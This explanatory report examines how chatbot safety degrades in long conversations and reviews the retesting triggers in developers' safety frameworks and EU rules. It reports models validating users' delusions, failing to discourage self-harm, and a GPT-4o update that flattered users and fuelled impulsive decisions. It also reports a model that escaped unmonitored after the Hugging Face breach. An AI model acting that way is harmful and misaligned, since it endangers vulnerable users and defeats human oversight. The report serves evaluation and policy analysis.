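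In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a persistent user with a harmful goal. The three openly available models gave safe first replies 85–100% of the time. The rate fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first. The experiment used only two starting prompts and fairly small models. An automatic filter, Llama Guard 4, classified the replies. Chen and colleagues found that this filter missed almost half of harmful passages even in short inputs, so the true rates may be lower.

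Across two studies of delusions, longer histories made some models less safe and others safer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations from 18 people who had suffered psychological harm and had current models write the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models 0, 50 or 116 turns of a conversation in which a fictional user becomes convinced that reality is a simulation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse with more history, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly because the history gave them more evidence that something was wrong. Developers therefore can't predict how safe a model will be in long conversations by adjusting its short-test results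 by a standard amount.

A model can also recognise a problem without acting on it. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a user developing psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the messages as a possible clinical problem on day 3, GPT-4o did so on day 22, and four models never did. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem consistently from day 21 but never suggested a break from the chatbot. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days could easily change in a repeat. The researchers considered Haiku's reaction premature, which is a problem if it puts off people who are merely stressed.

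### Warning signs spread over a conversation

Peart and colleagues separated the effect of spreading out information from the effect of conversation length. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks over 21 turns and gives five signs of distress, such as poor sleep or withdrawal from friends. Either all five signs came in the last message, or one came every fifth turn. Two support workers specified the response they expected, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. Their expectations hardly changed when the signs were spread out.

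| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Both versions were equally long, so length can't explain the gap. The scoring probably exaggerates the gap, because it counted only the reply to the last message. A model that suggested seeing a doctor at turn 16 but didn't repeat the advice got no credit for it. The lower scores also include many replies that offered some help. GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71% of the conversations with the signs spread out, though the support workers usually wanted more.

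*DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, shows a much smaller difference. Models scored 74.2% on single-turn tasks and 68.5% on multi-turn tasks. These averages do not isolate the effect of spreading the same information over several turns, so they do not contradict the larger gap.

### OpenAI's admission and the changes since

In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide in April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, as Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Other families have sued OpenAI, Google and the companion service Character.AI, alleging that chatbots reinforced delusions, encouraged dependence or contributed to deaths. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several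 cases over teenagers' suicides, though the settlements do not establish what caused the deaths.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI also said its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It promised to strengthen safeguards in long conversations and to study how to keep them working across conversations.

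OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

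In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the model still fails. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

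Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 a month or two after this announcement, and it met their standard in 3% of conversations with scattered signs of distress. The two results are compatible because the researchers used the API, without ChatGPT's system prompt or memory, and their scenarios involved distress short of a crisis, while OpenAI had concentrated on acute danger.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

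The best-documented failure of a routine update involved the model's manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released over 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

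The update changed the model's memory, used more recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

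The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including its behaviour tests, and the small group of users in a comparison trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial than to the testers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

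By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said that it would:

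- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The update changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it gave the model new capabilities. Re-testing only after a new tool or a higher capability score would have missed this change. Monitoring user satisfaction might even have made the update look like a success, because people often like being agreed with.

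More capable models do not reliably behave better either. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, in about 50% of replies, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 16% for the newer GPT-5.4. Developers therefore also need to re-evaluate a model when they change its training rewards, system prompt or memory, and when its measured behaviour shifts. A later section covers the thresholds for these shifts.

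### Tests that longer context or new memory calls for

When the context window grows, testers should first find out how much of it the model can use. They can set tasks that depend on facts far apart in a large program or archive, and record the model's success at several lengths up to the new limit. To test profiling, they can give the model years of posts supplied by consenting volunteers, ask it for each volunteer's neighbourhood, routine and employer, and compare its accuracy and speed with those of a human doing the same search.

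Testers should also run the filters on the same range of lengths. They can put a short forbidden passage at the start, middle and end of otherwise harmless text, then divide a harmful request among several sections so that no single chunk reveals it. They should also check how often the filters block long, harmless documents.

For conversations, three versions of the same scenario separate the possible causes of a failure:

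1. All the warning signs come in one message of a short conversation.
2. The same message comes at the end of a long, ordinary conversation.
3. The signs are spread through that long conversation.

If a model does worse on the second version than on the first, that suggests length is the problem, and if it does worse on the third than on the second, that suggests the problem is how the warning signs are spread out. Testers should score every reply, so that a model gets credit for offering help early. They also need a version with no warning signs, to catch a model that treats ordinary tiredness as an emergency.

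When a product gains memory, testers should put a warning sign in one conversation and a related request in another, days later, and check whether the model connects them. They should run the sycophancy tests with an empty memory and again with one full of the user's opinions. If users can delete stored details, testers should confirm that the model stops using the deleted ones.

All these tests should cover the finished product as well as the programming interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two and notes that testers almost never use the chat applications in which people have these conversations. Replaying old conversations helps, but the recorded user messages don't respond to the new model's replies, so some failures will appear only in use. OpenAI found this with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Unwanted behaviour that the company's existing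 tests had missed appeared during limited, monitored use. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring.

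## Which changes trigger new tests under developers' own frameworks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. A framework can also commit the developer to testing a deployed model again. The earliest frameworks set numerical triggers for retesting, such as a fourfold increase in computing power or the passing of three months. Most current ones rely on the developer to judge whether a change is "significant" or "material", which makes it harder to know whether a new tool or a better scaffold calls for new tests.

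### The fourfold rule and its safety buffer

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed supplementing thorough reassessments with light ones about every three months and before large updates. The three-month schedule means that a model comes up for review even if nobody has logged a change to it.

Anthropic adopted a similar scheme in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

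The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer. The tests had to raise the alarm while a model was still at least a factor of six below the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If D is the dangerous level and C is the effective compute of a model that has just passed, then C is less than D/6. The next test comes no later than 4C, and

4C < 4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67D

If the developer had estimated D correctly, scaling alone therefore could not make the model dangerous between two tests. But that left a margin of only 1.5 times for everything else. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance on the tasks they helped with by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so a single one could use up the whole buffer. The three-month tests were meant to catch such gains, but a new technique could still arrive the day after a test.

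Effective compute is also a poor guide to narrow gains because it tracks general ability. Giving a model a web browser or letting it run for longer doesn't change its effective compute. In AISI's hacking exercises, a larger token budget alone let the best models complete tasks about seven times as long. A rule based only on training compute would not have required testing those models again.

OpenAI (2023) chose a smaller multiple in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Testing more often means effective compute grows less between tests, but it doesn't make effective compute a more sensitive measure of gains from tools or in single skills.

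### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic (2026) reports lapses in following its own rule in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. In one field, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. The missing techniques seem more serious than the three-day delay, because an attacker can easily make several attempts.

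Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but extended the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It also replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer size.

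The same version included a trigger based on a specific skill, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Under the first policy, a model with this ability would have automatically required stricter safeguards. Anthropic changed the threshold to a "checkpoint", so a model that reached it would undergo more evaluation first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the rule of fourfold effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements.

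Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, contains no compute multiple that would trigger new tests. It relies mainly on Risk Reports, which Anthropic commits to publishing every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and some that only Anthropic's staff use. It must give test results for each model, describe the safeguards and assess the overall risk, although Anthropic can assess similar models together. The policy does not require new results, so a report could rely on tests from a model's original release.

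A Risk Report describes the models as they stood on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this date so that staff would not have to incorporate last-minute changes. If two reports are published six months apart, a change made just after the first coverage date could take about seven months to appear in a Risk Report.

Between reports, Anthropic will publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For a model used only inside the company, it will publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed.

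A narrow gain in a deployed model will rarely meet this condition. Adding a new tool to Fable 5.1 would not meet it, because the policy refers to deploying a more capable model. A smaller model that gained one dangerous skill but remained weaker than Mythos 5.1 overall probably would not either. The policy also has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests for cyberattack capabilities and reports the results in its system cards.

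Changes to safeguards get more attention. Anthropic commits to keep its practices consistent with its last Risk Report, or to track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in the next report. People outside the company may therefore learn of a relaxed filter only months later. For weapons risks, Anthropic also continually looks for new ways around its filters, using bounties, adversarial testing and intelligence about attackers. This can reveal failures that no scheduled test would have caught.

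When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It did so because it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It is easier to establish that a new model outperforms a particular old one than that it falls short of an abstract threshold. Anthropic published such a report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

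### Which updates OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no compute multiple or fixed interval. It covers a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report, OpenAI's internal document on its protections against a particular risk, already deals with the risks at that threshold. The framework gives four examples:

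- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- any agent, including significant ones used only inside the company, that substantially advances the frontier of capability;
- a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

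The third example covers changes that leave the weights unchanged. Some capability thresholds also involve tools. In biology, a model can reach Critical by completing the whole process of engineering or synthesising a threat without human help once connected to suitable equipment. OpenAI would therefore have reason to reassess a model before connecting it to an automated laboratory, even if the model had not changed.

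Every model covered by OpenAI's framework first goes through automated tests with warning scores fixed in advance. OpenAI says it needs automated tests because it now releases models more often. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. The group also decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases.

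The condition about existing Safeguards Reports excludes many gains. OpenAI already treats Astra as High in biology, so a better scaffold triggers the framework there only if it might take the model to Critical or make the existing reports inapplicable. In cybersecurity, Astra has already reached the top level, so it has no further threshold to cross. This may explain why OpenAI tested filters and behaviour when it launched its dots agents but published no new results for dangerous capabilities.

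That approach is reasonable if the safeguards work equally well however capable the model becomes within its level. It is less safe if a few harmful requests always get through. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in a hundred, and a new tool makes each answer three times as likely to lead to a successful attack. The expected number of successful attacks triples even though the filter's score stays the same.

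The example about incremental updates is difficult to apply because OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only by looking for it. A quick test of every update would solve this, but the framework requires automated tests only for models it already covers. The word "unexpectedly" is also odd, since a gain can be dangerous even if the developer planned it. A planned gain could still fall under the general rule, because the four cases are only examples.

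A footnote covers models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one that did not cross a High threshold. These ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. This is reasonable for quantization, which usually makes a model somewhat less capable, but less convincing for fine-tuning, which can greatly improve one skill, as Toolformer's extra training with tools did.

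The presumption matters less as OpenAI's models improve. It cannot apply to versions derived from Astra in biology or cybersecurity, where Astra is above the High threshold. It could still apply to them in AI self-improvement, where Astra is below that threshold.

The framework only partly covers abilities that people discover after release. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, watches for new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. But the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to rerunning improved tests on models already in use. It does commit OpenAI to act if there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected. OpenAI must then check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient.

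### OpenAI's six-month check

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks. The new document partly follows the EU's code of practice and sets out when OpenAI will update a Model Report, which records its assessment of a model.

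For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will complete a risk assessment and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". This could happen after further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk, or a serious incident. In principle, any of these could trigger a new assessment even if the model has not reached a higher capability level.

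Every six months, OpenAI will also decide whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

This is a check on whether a document needs updating, and OpenAI could complete it without running any new tests. To rely on the first exception, OpenAI has to know whether capabilities have changed, but the tests that would show this are optional. Under the framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" run light evaluations after releasing an updated model or when it has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. Anyone reviewing a decision that nothing material changed should therefore ask which tests support it.

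The exception for an upcoming model saves work when the old model is about to be retired. But launches are sometimes delayed, and developers often keep an old model available after releasing its successor, so customers may go on using it for months. Tests of the new model show little about an old one that has different filters or tools.

A less prominent provision of OpenAI's framework may be more useful. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. If these conditions are specific, they are a list of triggers for that model. For example, a release decision might depend on the model having no access to laboratory equipment, or on an attack costing more than a certain amount. Staff could then check each proposed change against the list. The framework does not specifically commit OpenAI to publishing the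 conditions, so outsiders may be unable to do the same.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. This followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the first evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The same problem can affect any trigger that depends on a capability forecast, because the developer skips the precaution when its forecast is too low.

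OpenAI's new monitoring rule leaves less to judgement. It requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff still have to decide whether a model is as capable as Sol, but no longer have to predict whether a particular run will be dangerous. OpenAI could write a similar rule for re-evaluation, such as one requiring a light test whenever a model at least as capable as Sol gains a new tool.

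In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI expected to revise the document before any of its models reached Critical. But on 1 September it rated Astra as Critical using version 2's thresholds, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by late November.

Version 2 also called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused part of its training, described new safeguards in separate announcements and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before it published the rating. OpenAI has placed stricter controls on Astra, but its published rule on which updates need new tests still dates from April 2025.

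### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's frameworks also moved away from numerical triggers. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3, from September 2025, calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a deployed model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The phrase "meaningful new capabilities" suits narrow gains better than a compute multiple does because it could cover a single new skill, but Google DeepMind decides which capabilities are meaningful.

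Microsoft's framework of February 2025 has one of the clearest rules for gains after release. It requires general capability tests at least every six months to detect improvements from fine-tuning and tools, followed by a deeper assessment of any model that shows frontier capabilities. These tests could still miss a narrow gain that hardly affects general scores. Amazon's framework, from the same month, commits the company to re-evaluating deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully enhance their capabilities. This rightly puts the test before users receive the update, but it does not cover a new scaffold that a customer builds.

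Meta's February 2025 framework focuses on the period before release, with repeated evaluations as a model nears or completes training. xAI's August 2025 framework sets numerical limits on some test results, such as a rate of dishonest answers below 50% on the MASK benchmark. Staff can use these limits to decide whether a model has failed a test, but they also need to know when to run it.

The table compares the main triggers. "Firmness" refers to how much the developer has left to its own judgement.

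| Framework | Trigger | Scope | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Fixed numbers |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Comprehensive assessment | Fixed numbers |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months | Risk Report on all public models and some internal ones | Fixed interval, but results need not be new |
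| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Deployment of a "significantly more capable" model | Separate analysis of that model | Required, but Anthropic judges what is significant |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A new or updated deployment that could reach a threshold without adequate existing safeguards | Automated tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Required, but OpenAI judges what is plausible |
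| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds | Risk assessment and updated report for models under the EU's AI Act | Required, but OpenAI judges what is material |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Six months | Decision on updating reports for the most capable models | Required, with three exceptions |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | An updated model, or reason to suspect a change in risk | Light evaluation | Optional |
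| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Further risk assessment of later versions | Google DeepMind judges what is meaningful |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Six months | General capability tests, then a deeper assessment if needed | Fixed minimum frequency |
| Amazon, 2025 | A major update that could enhance capabilities | Re-evaluation before the update | Required, but Amazon judges what is major |

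### Harms below the severity limits

Even a large gain triggers no new tests under these frameworks if the harm it makes possible is too small. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

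Most fraud falls below both. It would take 25 million fake receipts for $40 lunches to cause $1 billion in losses, and each would normally be a separate incident. Because the limit applies to single incidents, a tool that made small frauds a thousand times more common could cause enormous total losses without crossing it.

The limits are an even worse fit for sexualised images of real people, like those Grok posted. The women in them mainly suffered humiliation, fear and loss of control over their own likeness, which counts of deaths and property losses don't measure. The deaths that families have linked to long conversations with chatbots would also be difficult to count under a limit of 50 deaths in a single incident, because they occurred separately.

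OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also excludes some risks by category. The company removed persuasion from it in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would deal with such risks through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models after release. The newer framework lists harmful manipulation, but OpenAI describes its approach to it as exploratory and considers monitoring generally more suitable than tests before release. A model could therefore become much better at influencing people without triggering a full assessment under either framework.

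High thresholds make sense because senior leaders would have less time for risks from weapons and large cyberattacks if they had to review every update that might help with petty fraud. Both companies also have other policies for lesser harms, and OpenAI used its own when it tested GPT-4o's image generation.

If an update does not meet the conditions for new tests in OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety framework, that shows only that the developer did not expect it to cause a catastrophe. A developer that relies on its framework to decide when to test again will have no trigger for most of the harms that image and voice upgrades have caused. It needs separate triggers in its ordinary product reviews, with lower thresholds based on total harm across all users.

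### The case for flexible wording and the critics' reply

Anthropic gives several reasons for abandoning precise rules. Tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or flag a model that is still far from dangerous. The best tests also change too often for the company's board to approve each one beforehand. And a tight schedule can produce worse evidence, as Anthropic believes its three-month interval did.

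Anthropic has acknowledged that its threshold for automated AI research had "proven difficult to operationalize". In version 3.0, the company described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could interpret this as a doubling of either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, so in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. In July it revised the threshold again to cover a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate because other sources of progress have slowed.

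According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

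Critics reply that a developer can satisfy loose wording almost whatever it does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, considers the framework better structured than its predecessor but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them scores of between 8% and 35%. It found that the companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a number, staff have little to compare a change with when they decide whether it is "material".

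The developers' arguments are stronger for the content of tests than for their timing. A company may need to replace an outdated biology test, but it can still commit to testing every update or testing at least every six months. Anthropic's experience supports a longer interval, but Anthropic still kept a fixed one. Competition is also a weaker argument against testing than against pausing development, because a few automated tests cost far less than a pause and a developer can run them even if its rivals do not.

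Exact rules also make failures visible. Because its policy specified three months, Anthropic could report that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. The company now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer can easily check whether a Risk Report appeared within six months, but would find it much harder to judge whether Anthropic should have considered a particular model "significantly more capable". The annual review covers procedure, not the substance of such decisions.

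## Which changes trigger a new assessment under the law

A developer that departs from its own framework mainly risks criticism. In the EU it can now also face a fine, and three American states have passed laws requiring a public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. These rules mostly require developers to write down their own triggers, and they give regulators some means of enforcing those triggers. None of them specifies a skill or test score that makes re-evaluation compulsory.

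### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act does not specify when the developer must evaluate the model again.

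That detail is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this some other way. CSET calls this advantage a "presumption of conformity", although the Act reserves that stronger status for formal European standards. Meta announced that it would not sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

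The chapter covers models, not finished products, but it defines a model broadly. Versions with different tools or safeguards count as versions of the same model. Developers also have to consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. A change can therefore matter under the Code even if the weights stay the same.

### What calls for a light test and what calls for a full assessment

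Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, developers run light evaluations at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. For example, a developer might test every three months, or whenever it raises the token budget tenfold or gives the model a web browser. The Code sets no numbers, but the developer has to describe and justify its choices in its safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Light evaluations don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation.

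In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must do a full assessment before it first puts the model on the EU market and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires an update to the Model Report, the document in which it justifies accepting the model's risks. It does not have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

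Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- a condition has arisen that the developer had named in the report as one that would invalidate its reasoning;
- the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, more tools or more inference compute;
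- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or test methods have materially improved.

This list is better than those in most developers' frameworks. The second item covers both new abilities and changed behaviour, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users could qualify. The fifth covers abilities that a model already had. If someone publishes a scaffold that lets an old model finish attacks it used to fail, the developer may have to reassess the model even though the developer hasn't changed it.

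When the grounds for an update come from outside, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it. But if a deliberate change calls for an update, the developer must complete the full assessment and the new report before releasing the change in the EU. Under the Code, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations, and OpenAI launched its dots agents less than four weeks after Astra. To run a full set of new evaluations on such a product, a developer would have to start before releasing the underlying model.

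The Code does not define "materially", and much depends on how that word is read. A developer could argue that a powerful new tool changes nothing material because the model's safeguards still hold. The AI Office could reply that the Code lists additional tools as a ground in their own right. The developer's original justification for accepting the risk should usually settle the dispute. If the developer accepted the risk because the model could not do something, a tool that might let the model do it directly undermines that justification. If the developer relied on safeguards, the answer depends on whether it tested them with the tool connected.

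### The six-month update and its exceptions

For its most capable models on the EU market, a developer also has to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. There are three exceptions:

1. The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
2. The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
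3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

The first exception is narrow if read literally, because even a minor new tool is a change in affordances. OpenAI's governance framework restates the exception more loosely, applying it when capabilities have not "materially" changed.

The third exception lets a developer compare a model with a "safe reference model". The reference must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with its report already at the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The newer model then qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

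- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk. The developer can disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

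Models that qualify are also exempt from independent outside evaluation. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The comparison is useful for a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model, but it can miss a narrow gain. Two models may score the same on written biology questions even though only one can draw a legible diagram of a laboratory procedure. The third condition should cover this case if the developer knows about the difference, and the first should cover it if someone sees the diagram as a new route to harm. Neither condition helps if the developer relies only on the benchmarks.

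The six-month rule also covers fewer models than it seems to. At the pace of OpenAI's 2026 releases, a model may no longer be among its developer's most capable by the time its first update is due, even if many customers still use it.

### The objection that fixed dates ignore risk

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to an earlier version of the Code that called for developers to report every six months on whether they had followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate. The paper argued that such reports "are not risk-based" and would divert safety researchers into producing redundant documents. It recommended updates only when a major shift in a model's risk profile made them necessary.

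The final Code partly achieves this. Developers now review their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if something undermines them. The six-month rule applies only to the most capable models, with the three exceptions. Developers can reuse the parts of an assessment that still hold, so an updated assessment of a model that has barely changed should be fairly short.

The objection is reasonable for paperwork but much weaker for testing, because a developer often learns that a model's risk has shifted only by testing it. If developers wait to test until the risk profile has visibly changed, they can miss an ability that outsiders find in an unchanged product for as long as those outsiders keep it to themselves. A fixed date for testing limits how long the ability can go unnoticed.

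The same paper proposed limiting the Code to practices that developers can carry out "exclusively at the model layer". That would have left out tools and scaffolds, but under the final Code, developers are to test models with the tools and scaffolds they expect people to use.

### How the Code applies to three changes

A code sandbox, an isolated environment in which a model can run programs, is the easiest case. Measure 7.6 names additional tools, and the Code lists access to tools among the sources of systemic risk. Two of the four risks that every developer must assess, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control, become more serious when a model can act on its own output. If the original tests left out code execution, the developer should complete a full assessment before releasing the sandbox in the EU. If they included an equivalent sandbox, the developer can reuse the results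 but should check that the product has the same network access and time limits as the test.

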